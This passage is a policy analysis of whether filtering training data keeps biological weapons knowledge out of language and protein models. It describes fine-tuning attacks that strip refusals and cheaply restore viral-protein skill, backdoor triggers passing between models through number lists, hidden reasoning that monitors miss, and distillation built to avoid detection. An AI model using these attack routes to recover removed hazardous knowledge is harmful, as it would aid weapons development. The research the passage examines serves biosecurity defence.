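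To test the effect of this reduction, the researchers compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both to stop refusing so that refusals would not distort the scores. The two performed about equally on biology, though gpt-oss should have done worse if the reduction had worked. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Their one consolation was that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology text might not gain much quickly either.

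The comparison is a weak test of filtering. The two models differed in other ways, and the known difference in their biology data was that some datasets were halved, which is much milder than excluding them. If a developer discards half of its documents at random, a fact that appears in five of them has a 97 per cent chance of surviving in at least one. Wallace and colleagues did not compare gpt-oss with a copy trained without the CBRN filters, so they did not measure the filters' effect.

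OpenAI based its safety case on a simulated attack. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it to use a web browser and answer difficult biology questions. The training material included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, and exercises in finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures.

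The attacked model improved substantially on many of the biology tests. It scored below o3, a stronger closed model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and beat it by one point on the other. It still did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, when R1 also had a browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level of danger, which for biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

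OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model were therefore that it was not dangerous enough to withhold, even after the attack, and that it added little to what other open-weight models already offered. A more capable model might not pass the same test, and OpenAI's published evidence gives no reason to think that filtering would make such a model safe enough to release. If a treaty required developers only to filter their training data, a company could do what OpenAI did, truthfully report that it had complied, and release a model whose knowledge of biology the filter had hardly changed.

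OpenAI at least published a comparison. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complained in an interview with Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and partly for fear of copyright claims. Both motives would also make companies reluctant to open their training data to foreign inspectors. O'Brien worries that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. Neither Anthropic's results nor OpenAI's would justify treating it that way.

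### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Researchers connected with Anthropic have been working on an alternative that leaves the dangerous text in the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network's parameters for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on text labelled as being about that subject, the algorithm adjusts only the reserved parameters. When it trains on text labelled harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text changes all the parameters as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes most of what the model has learned about the subject.

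Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared it with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, SGTM left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but the model needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

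The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens of biology text for both SGTM and the strict filter, and 85 million for the weak filter. A model treated with Li and colleagues' unlearning method needed only 13 million. On this measure, removing knowledge learned in a reserved part of the model is about as durable as never teaching it.

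SGTM also tolerates labelling errors better than filtering, for which they are the main practical problem. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in Spanish, further Spanish text mostly changes those parameters even without a label, whereas a document missed by ordinary filtering changes parameters throughout the network.

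*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., July 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a technology company that carried out the work in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a separate group of artificial neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. Developers can delete any module or keep it for a trusted user. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. One training run gives 16 versions of this model, one for each combination of modules, while filtering would require training 16 separate models.

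Roland and colleagues scored each version by the fraction of its training an ordinary model had completed when it predicted the same text equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and a lower score on a removed subject means more thorough removal. GRAM nearly matched filtering on both kept and removed subjects. When the researchers hid the labels on half the training data, GRAM removed subjects much more thoroughly than filtering, scoring 0.60 on them against 0.85.

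Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of its own size on the deleted subject. This is encouraging, but they add that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. The security risk depends on how much help a model can give, and a large model with a module missing may still give more than a complete small model.

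The evidence on tampering is thin. Roland and colleagues simulated an attacker by fine-tuning their models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used against the Deep Ignorance models. They call this a limited adversary and expect a better-equipped one to recover part of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect the models' ability to perform a dangerous task, and they don't know how later training would affect the separation between modules. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to fail when an attacker supplies the dangerous information in the prompt.

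Anthropic concedes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Wei had made much the same complaint about filtering. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure that it ever will. But AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*, published a few weeks after the paper, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the method a promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the rest of the model.

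### A safe and a dangerous model from one training run

A developer that used GRAM or SGTM would break a treaty banning training on listed material, however harmless the published model was. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the general parameters also learned from about half of the sensitive batches, although Anthropic's simplified summary describes them as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. Even after deleting every module, the developer would be left with a model trained on banned documents.

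Negotiators could instead write the clause to require that no published model contain the listed knowledge. This might be enough to keep that knowledge from criminals. Scientists would also find the treaty easier to accept, because a vaccine laboratory could apply to use the complete version of a model.

It would do much less to restrain governments. Under a filtering rule, a state that wanted the dangerous model would first have to collect the missing material and train on it. With GRAM, the state would already have that model. It could break its promise by keeping a module file that it claimed to have deleted, and no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million parameters, which would take up about 100 megabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter and fit easily on a memory stick. Modules for a leading commercial model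 would be much bigger, but still far smaller than the whole model.

Leaking the module would also do more damage than leaking a few documents. The module fits the published model exactly, so anyone who obtained it could put it back into any copy already in circulation and restore the missing knowledge without further training.

O'Brien's arrangement, in which a company adds the sensitive knowledge after pretraining, would fit a ban more easily. The general model would never have trained on the listed material, and the treaty could license the specialist version separately. Roland and colleagues tested something similar by training small removable add-ons, called LoRA adapters, on top of a filtered model. With complete labels, these worked about as well as GRAM. A stolen add-on would be just as dangerous as a stolen module, but inspectors could apply the same rule to the general model as to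 any other. When half the labels were missing, however, the add-ons did no better than filtering, because the general model had learned from the unlabelled sensitive documents. A ban on all training with listed material would therefore rule out GRAM, the method that works best when the filter is imperfect.

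## Biological sequence models: leaving out viral data

Developers can label genetic sequences in training data much more reliably than prose. Biologists use a separate family of AI models that train on strings of letters representing DNA or proteins. The developers of two well-known ones, Evo 2 and ESM3, left viruses out of the training data as a safety measure, but other researchers have since fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral data. In February 2026, a group of scientists and lawyers proposed controlling the most dangerous new data before any AI developer could obtain them.

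### How sequence models differ from language models

*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2 trains by predicting the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word. Some protein models train by filling in hidden letters, each of which stands for an amino acid. Evolution tends to remove mutations that cripple an organism, so a model trained on millions of surviving sequences can estimate how much damage a new mutation would do, even if nobody has labelled the sequences with their functions. Some of these models can also generate new sequences.

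A sequence model could help a skilled person design a virus, though it cannot explain to a novice how to grow one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts or generates more transmissible variants of pandemic pathogens. Someone would still have to make and test the result, but generated genomes can work. Arc Institute, which led the work on the Evo 2 model, reports in its update *Evo 2* that 16 of 285 AI-designed bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) multiplied and held back the bacteria they were designed to attack.

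Sequence data are convenient for a treaty because public databases already sort them by organism. Negotiators could list families of viruses, and a simple program could find the matching entries. O'Brien and colleagues had to work much harder to filter ordinary text, and the result was less precise.

Some biological data are also expensive to produce. Most known sequences are public, but a sequence does not fully reveal how a virus behaves. Functional data, which record what happens when a sequence changes, come from laboratory experiments that need equipment and expertise. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a US National Academies chapter. If only a few laboratories hold a dataset, a government has some chance of restricting it.

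### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two versions of the model, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. They trained the larger one on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and people) but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They then published the parameters, code and training data.

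The exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked, although it was competitive with the best models of its kind on bacterial and human proteins. When Arc Institute staff tried to make the model produce proteins from pathogenic viruses, the output was "effectively random".

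The company EvolutionaryScale also filtered the training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model. Its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the company removed data on viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do. The open model became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly worse on other proteins.

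These precautions are voluntary and uncommon. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the Evo series among only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguard. ESM-2, an older protein model that anyone can download, has no viral filter.

### Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses

Users had already undone the exclusion in the first Evo model by fine-tuning it on viral data, according to CSIS. Two research groups then tried the same thing with Evo 2.

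Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting other human viruses. It also outperformed a copy fine-tuned on bacteriophages, so the gain did not come merely from training on more viruses of any kind. The fine-tuning data did not include the Covid-19 virus, but the model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, at identifying variants of that virus that escape immunity. This means that, given one escape variant and one ordinary variant, it would pick out the escape variant about 60 per cent of the time.

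*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that a short, cheap round of fine-tuning on related viruses greatly improved the smaller Evo 2 model's predictions of viral genomes. The model's estimates of the effects of mutations also improved but remained poor. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a later summary by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, put the correlation between these estimates and laboratory results at around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, and called this far too low for reliable malicious use.

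The same group found that the original Evo 2, before any fine-tuning, contained some useful information about viruses. A simple statistical model trained on Evo 2's internal activity predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as a version of ESM-2 did. The group concluded that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone". A milder explanation is that viral proteins share much of their chemistry with other proteins, so a model can learn something about them from permitted data. No filter for viruses would prevent that kind of indirect learning.

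Neither group could determine how much protection the filter had originally given, because they had no copy of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would also have scored 0.6 on the immune-escape test, fine-tuning restored everything the filter took away. If it would have scored 0.9, most of the protection survived. Wei and colleagues did compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered model, ESM-2, but ESM-2 was trained on different data and is not especially good at viral proteins.

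### The protein-model study of October 2026

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made the missing comparison by training every model themselves. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They used the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on a public collection of nearly 50 million protein sequences and others on filtered copies of it. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens. They tried four filters, each broader than the last and removing everything the previous one did.

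| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers did not train the largest model with the two narrowest filters. They sorted the sequences by looking up each organism in public databases. They used government control lists to identify especially dangerous pathogens for testing, which took some manual work. Nine entries on the lists had no automatic match in the database, one match was false, and three viruses that cause human disease had no record of infecting humans. These errors are small compared with those of a text filter, and a treaty body could correct them one by one.

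The researchers tested the models in three ways. First, the models predicted hidden amino acids in proteins that were not in their training data. Second, the models ranked mutations by how harmful they were, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. Third, the researchers checked whether the models' internal activity revealed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

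Filtering all viruses out of the training data made models of every size worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. On the mutation test, the loss was clear only in the two largest models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their average correlation with the viral measurements rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both cases. On the folding test, filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model, and raised it slightly on other proteins.

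Most of this damage was to the models' ability with retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Among the families with enough test sequences to judge, retroviruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the largest model's loss at filling in viral proteins. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss on the mutation test. There was almost no loss for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so the filter had more ability to remove there. An average across all viruses therefore overstates how much filtering reduced the models' ability with the influenza family, which is one of the most important for pandemics.

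A narrow filter did surprisingly well. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing 42 times as many sequences made the drop in performance at filling in viral proteins only 1.6 times as large. On this evidence, a developer could remove about a thousandth of the sequences and get more than half of the broader filter's effect. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had warned that the main option for keeping harmful abilities out of biological models was to exclude large swaths of data. The drop was also largely limited to the virus families that the filter had removed, so these models did not learn much about one family from the others.

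But the effect was cheap to reverse. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences, both the gap-filling and the mutation scores rose to match the unfiltered models' on average. Fine-tuning took less than half a per cent as much data as pretraining at every model size. For the largest model, it took between 14 and 24 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is a billion billion FLOP), which would cost less than $80 in rented computing time. They estimate that one attack of the kind O'Brien and colleagues ran on the Deep Ignorance language models would cost about $50.

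The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between their two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring a model ten times the size of their largest would cost about $800, which would not deter many attackers. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, but for proteins that cost is small because most of the sequences are public.

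Fine-tuning on data that a ban on viral data would allow also restored some of the ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on the viral mutation tests rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 per cent of the gap with the original unfiltered model, but only 33 per cent on a separate set of viral tests. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still scored higher.

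This is the best available experiment on filtering in sequence models, but it has limits. The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences between model sizes could be chance. They also trained for far fewer steps than the 500,000 used for ESM-2, and they think longer training would have increased the filter's effect. They did not test models that look up related proteins while running, and filtering may matter less for those. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has established how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm.

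### Controlling new data at the source

If filtered models are easy to retrain, one response is to keep the most useful data away from people who might retrain them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) makes this case. The companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what a model could learn from them. Despite the similar name, they are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

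| Level | Data it covers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below, which is the vast majority | No restrictions; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Proof of the user's identity, physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
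| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more transmissible, virulent or evasive than known natural ones, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, and the strictest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their code to the data and receive only results that someone had checked. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data there, they could not take its parameters out. British and American health researchers already use environments like this for patient records, though not for very large AI training runs.

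Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal. The rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories, which many American research rules do not cover.

The proposal applies only to data that scientists have yet to create, so it would not have stopped any of the fine-tuning described above, which used viral sequences that were already public. It also assumes that laboratory measurements of viruses are the data most needed to build a dangerous model. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can learn enough that way, most of the dangerous data are already public and the levels would need revision.

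The October study gives the proposal some support, because its models depended on data from the particular family of viruses they were tested on. This support is not independent, since two of the study's researchers, Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also worked on the data levels. The study also tested removing sequences, but not removing the functional data that the higher levels protect.

### Objections to the data levels

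*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a writer who admires the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, discusses how it would have worked in the first days of the outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This exemption would cover most of a pandemic but not its beginning, when fast sharing matters most and nobody yet knows whether a cluster of cases is significant. A rule that left data open until an official restricted them would be safer for public health, but some of the data would spread before they were restricted.

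Another complaint is that policies should not begin from the risk of misuse. Lu and Lewis (2025) make it in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, written before the Science paper, and want governments to promote the benefits of biological AI as actively as they limit its dangers. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that the vast majority of data would stay open. They add that common standards could improve the quality of the controlled data, and that developers could worry less about publishing models if attackers lacked the data to retrain them.

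The burden on virologists could still be heavy. Committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to decide, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite complaints that some decisions look arbitrary. Deadlines and appeals are a sensible answer, but the secure environments would also need expensive computing that small laboratories could not afford without public money.

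How much data to restrict is also unsettled. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) supports tiered access but regards it as an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or broader biological data would have to be covered too. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) overstated the agreement by reporting that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. They had endorsed an earlier, more general appeal, made after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

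Governments also have reasons to oppose leaving biological data out of training. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* argues that such data are especially important for unlocking AI's potential. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets. A government that sees its data as an advantage over rivals may be willing to keep them from foreigners without agreeing to stop training on them itself.

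### What a treaty could borrow

Viral sequences are probably the easiest dangerous material for a treaty to define. An annex could list virus families, and developers in different countries who applied it to the same database would remove nearly the same sequences. Removing these sequences does little harm to a model's performance on other tasks, but virologists and vaccine researchers would lose abilities they need.

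Tests of a published model could also be simple. Brixi and colleagues measured how well Evo 2 predicted the viruses they had excluded, and its poor predictions confirmed that the exclusion had worked. Very good predictions for a listed family would be suspicious. Poor predictions would be weaker evidence that the data had been left out, because even an unfiltered model predicts some families badly. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that closed or state-controlled datasets can leave outsiders unable to judge what a model can do.

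Annex A would need a separate and much lower size threshold for models trained on biological sequences, because a threshold designed for chatbots would not cover even the largest model in the October study. Pretraining that model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations for each parameter and token), roughly a quarter of what each Deep Ignorance model needed. At the researchers' own prices, that is about $19,000 of computing time.

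Control at the source suits data that do not exist yet and that few laboratories can produce. Bloomfield and colleagues believe it will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules, because open data cross borders easily. A treaty could require such rules without requiring inspections of training runs. The controls would work best against criminals, who, unlike states, cannot easily repeat the experiments that produce the data.

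Almost none of this helps with general text. Dangerous passages in scientific papers carry no label comparable to the name of a virus family, and people can paraphrase, translate or summarise them. The papers are already published, so it is too late to control them at the source. A language model that had never trained on these papers might still operate a sequence model that had trained on viruses, and developers are already combining the two kinds of system. A treaty that restricted only one kind would not prevent this.

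## Experiments on learning what the training data leave out

The evidence for indirect learning is stronger for some routes than for others, and nearly all of it comes from harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. The table summarizes the evidence as of October 2026 and includes, for comparison, two routes from the experiments on filtered language and protein models.

| Route | What researchers have shown | Does it work for weapons knowledge? |
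|---|---|---|
| Reading the missing text in the prompt | Filtered language models answered questions about proxy papers | Very likely, for simple questions |
| Training on related data that the filter allows | Filtered protein models regained part of their skill with viral proteins | Partly shown, on real viruses |
| Distillation from a model that has the knowledge | Developers pass on general abilities this way | Likely, on indirect evidence |
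| Out-of-context reasoning | Models identified cities and simple mathematical functions | Conjecture |
| Subliminal learning, through data that look unrelated | Models picked up preferences, hidden triggers and an artificial skill | Conjecture |
| Derivation from general science | AI systems have contributed to new results in mathematics | Conjecture |

### Combining hints from many documents

The standard experiment on out-of-context reasoning, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024), used models that are now old. It tested whether a model could infer a censored fact from traces of it in other documents. The researchers gave a city a meaningless name, such as City 50337, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities. No statement revealed which city it was, and the other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers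 did this for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each. They added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

When asked which city the name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. They put 57 per cent probability on the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. They did this without writing out any reasoning. An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt essentially failed. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the locations during training, rather than recalling the statements and combining them when asked.

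Other tasks used mathematics. After training on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, the models could often write down a simple rule such as "add 14", but they struggled with more complex ones. In another task, they had to learn how often a coin landed heads from the results of single flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with reasonable confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could tell from the probabilities the model gave which of the two coins it had trained on. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

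Treutlein and colleagues still thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in cases that mattered for safety. The models had trained on thousands of statements in a similar form about the same few unknowns, whereas hints about a laboratory method would be scattered among unrelated documents. The city task was also easier because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to attach a new name to it, but a model that had never encountered a dangerous method would have to construct it. The function task is a better comparison because the models also learned unusual functions such as "add 883", though that function is only one line of arithmetic.

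Later studies have mostly found a different kind of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes training models on facts about invented chatbots, then testing whether they could identify which chatbot had written sample replies. GPT-4o could do this for some of the chatbots' behaviours, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several stranger results. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could report that its code was insecure, and one that had learned nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. These models inferred a general character from narrow examples, the kind of learning that O'Brien and colleagues had suspected filters would not prevent.

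Models have been less successful at combining precise facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each was born in the same year as another person, and asks when one of those other people was born. Guessing would score 33 per cent. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, scored about 50 per cent, and most of the gain over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. All the facts were in the prompt, so this does not test out-of-context reasoning directly, but both tasks require a model to combine facts without writing out the steps.

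These models are small by 2026 standards, and leading systems now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such a system could recall hints from its training and combine them in writing, which avoids the difficulty. But written reasoning is visible, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* notes that fairly simple classifiers can monitor some of the reasoning in a prompt, while inference inside the network is much harder to detect.

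### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a stranger route, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out their procedure. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They had it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the answers. When they asked the student about animals, it too favoured cats. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the student still acquired the trait after the researchers had filtered the numbers for proper format.

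The effect normally requires that teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an attempt to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between two unrelated open-weight models, OLMo and Qwen. Qwen chose cats 2.0 per cent of the time before training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo, and 1.2 per cent afterwards. Across all six combinations of animal and direction, the largest rise was 1.3 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that the traits did not transfer. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher had answered a broad enough range of questions. Sharing a base model is also not always enough. An independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), found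 a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

A liking for cats is very different from technical knowledge, because the student already knows what a cat is and training only makes it mention cats more often. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect to a steering vector, a fixed pattern that pushes a model's answers in one direction when added to its internal activity. The student learns a pattern similar to the teacher's. A single steering vector is unlikely to supply the many separate facts that make up a laboratory method if the student has never learned them.

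Some of the evidence goes beyond preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, and of one artificial skill, predicting the outputs of a small network with random parameters. A skill is closer than a preference to the knowledge a treaty would restrict. It would be useful to take two copies of a filtered model, fine-tune one on the missing biology, and test whether training the other on the first copy's lists of numbers raised its score on WMDP. None of the studies described here did this.

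If technical knowledge ever did pass this way, the risk would be greatest within one company or among people adapting the same open-weight model, because their teacher and student models would share a base. Reading the training data would not reveal the transfer. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass even through scores alone. In that experiment, the student trained only on its own answers, and the model with the hidden trait only scored them. If technical knowledge passed in either way, an inspector would need to know which models had written or graded the training data, as well as what the data contained.

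### Distillation and the Kimi K3 accusation

Ordinary distillation is easier to explain and more important for a treaty. The student model trains on the teacher's answers about the subject itself, so it can learn facts directly. O'Brien and colleagues accidentally came close to demonstrating this for proxy knowledge. They had another model write false biology, which often raised their filtered models' scores.

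A teacher model that keeps its knowledge out of its output seems to pass on much less. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which researchers made a teacher unlearn a subject, then trained a new model from scratch on its output. The new model performed about as well as one trained only on harmless data. So distillation does not necessarily defeat exclusion, and what a student trained from scratch learns probably depends mostly on what the teacher writes.

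In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, identifies Fable as Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model.

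The public evidence that K3 was distilled from Fable was thin. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found it doing so in a significant share of its answers. That is consistent with training on Claude's output, but K3 could also have picked up the name from text by Claude that is common on the web, and the name isn't specific to Fable. In February Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fake accounts to have more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. This makes some distillation plausible, but it was months before Fable came out.

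Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that AI researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. Others doubted the timing. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) puts Fable's release on 1 July and K3's preview on 16 July, which would have left Moonshot 15 days. (Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 in June, so the interval may have been longer.)

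Moonshot had not commented when ASCII.jp reported the accusation. China's Ministry of Commerce responded by accusing many American companies of distilling Chinese models. On this evidence, it is fairly likely that Moonshot trained on some of Claude's output, but there is no good public case that Fable contributed much to K3.

Whatever the truth about K3, distillation would leave a large gap in the illustrative clause, which bans training on listed material. A developer could remove every listed paper from its collection and then train on millions of answers from a foreign model that had been trained on all of them. None of the answers would be a listed document, so a filter that matched documents against a list of titles would catch none of them. A classifier that judges content could catch some, if the developer applied it to machine-written text as strictly as to everything else.

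The amount of text need not be large. If one in a thousand of the 3.4 million alleged exchanges had concerned a listed subject, Moonshot would have had 3,400 answers about it. At 300 words each, those answers would total about a million words. Glarou and Jaggi needed roughly a tenth of that to retrain a filtered model, though they retrained it only to predict medical papers.

Safeguards on the teacher model would reduce this risk. A company copying Claude through its public service would have to get past Anthropic's classifiers, so it would mostly obtain knowledge of related subjects. An open-weight teacher has no such protection. A single country outside the treaty could publish a model with the dangerous knowledge, and developers everywhere could use it to generate training data.

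If negotiators extended the ban to the output of any model trained on listed material, it would cover the output of almost every existing model, and that output is already spread across the web. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) observe in *Introducing talkie* that modern models are all closely related, because they trained on the web either directly or through distillation and synthetic data. A workable rule would probably have to cover machine-written text about the listed subjects, whichever model produced it.

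### The argument from rediscovery

Critics of filtering argue that a capable enough model could rediscover anything a treaty might list, because people discovered it all by starting from knowledge that a filter would leave in place. The model would use general biology, chemistry and reasoning skill, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. On this view, filtering works only on models too weak to be very dangerous, and it becomes less useful as models improve.

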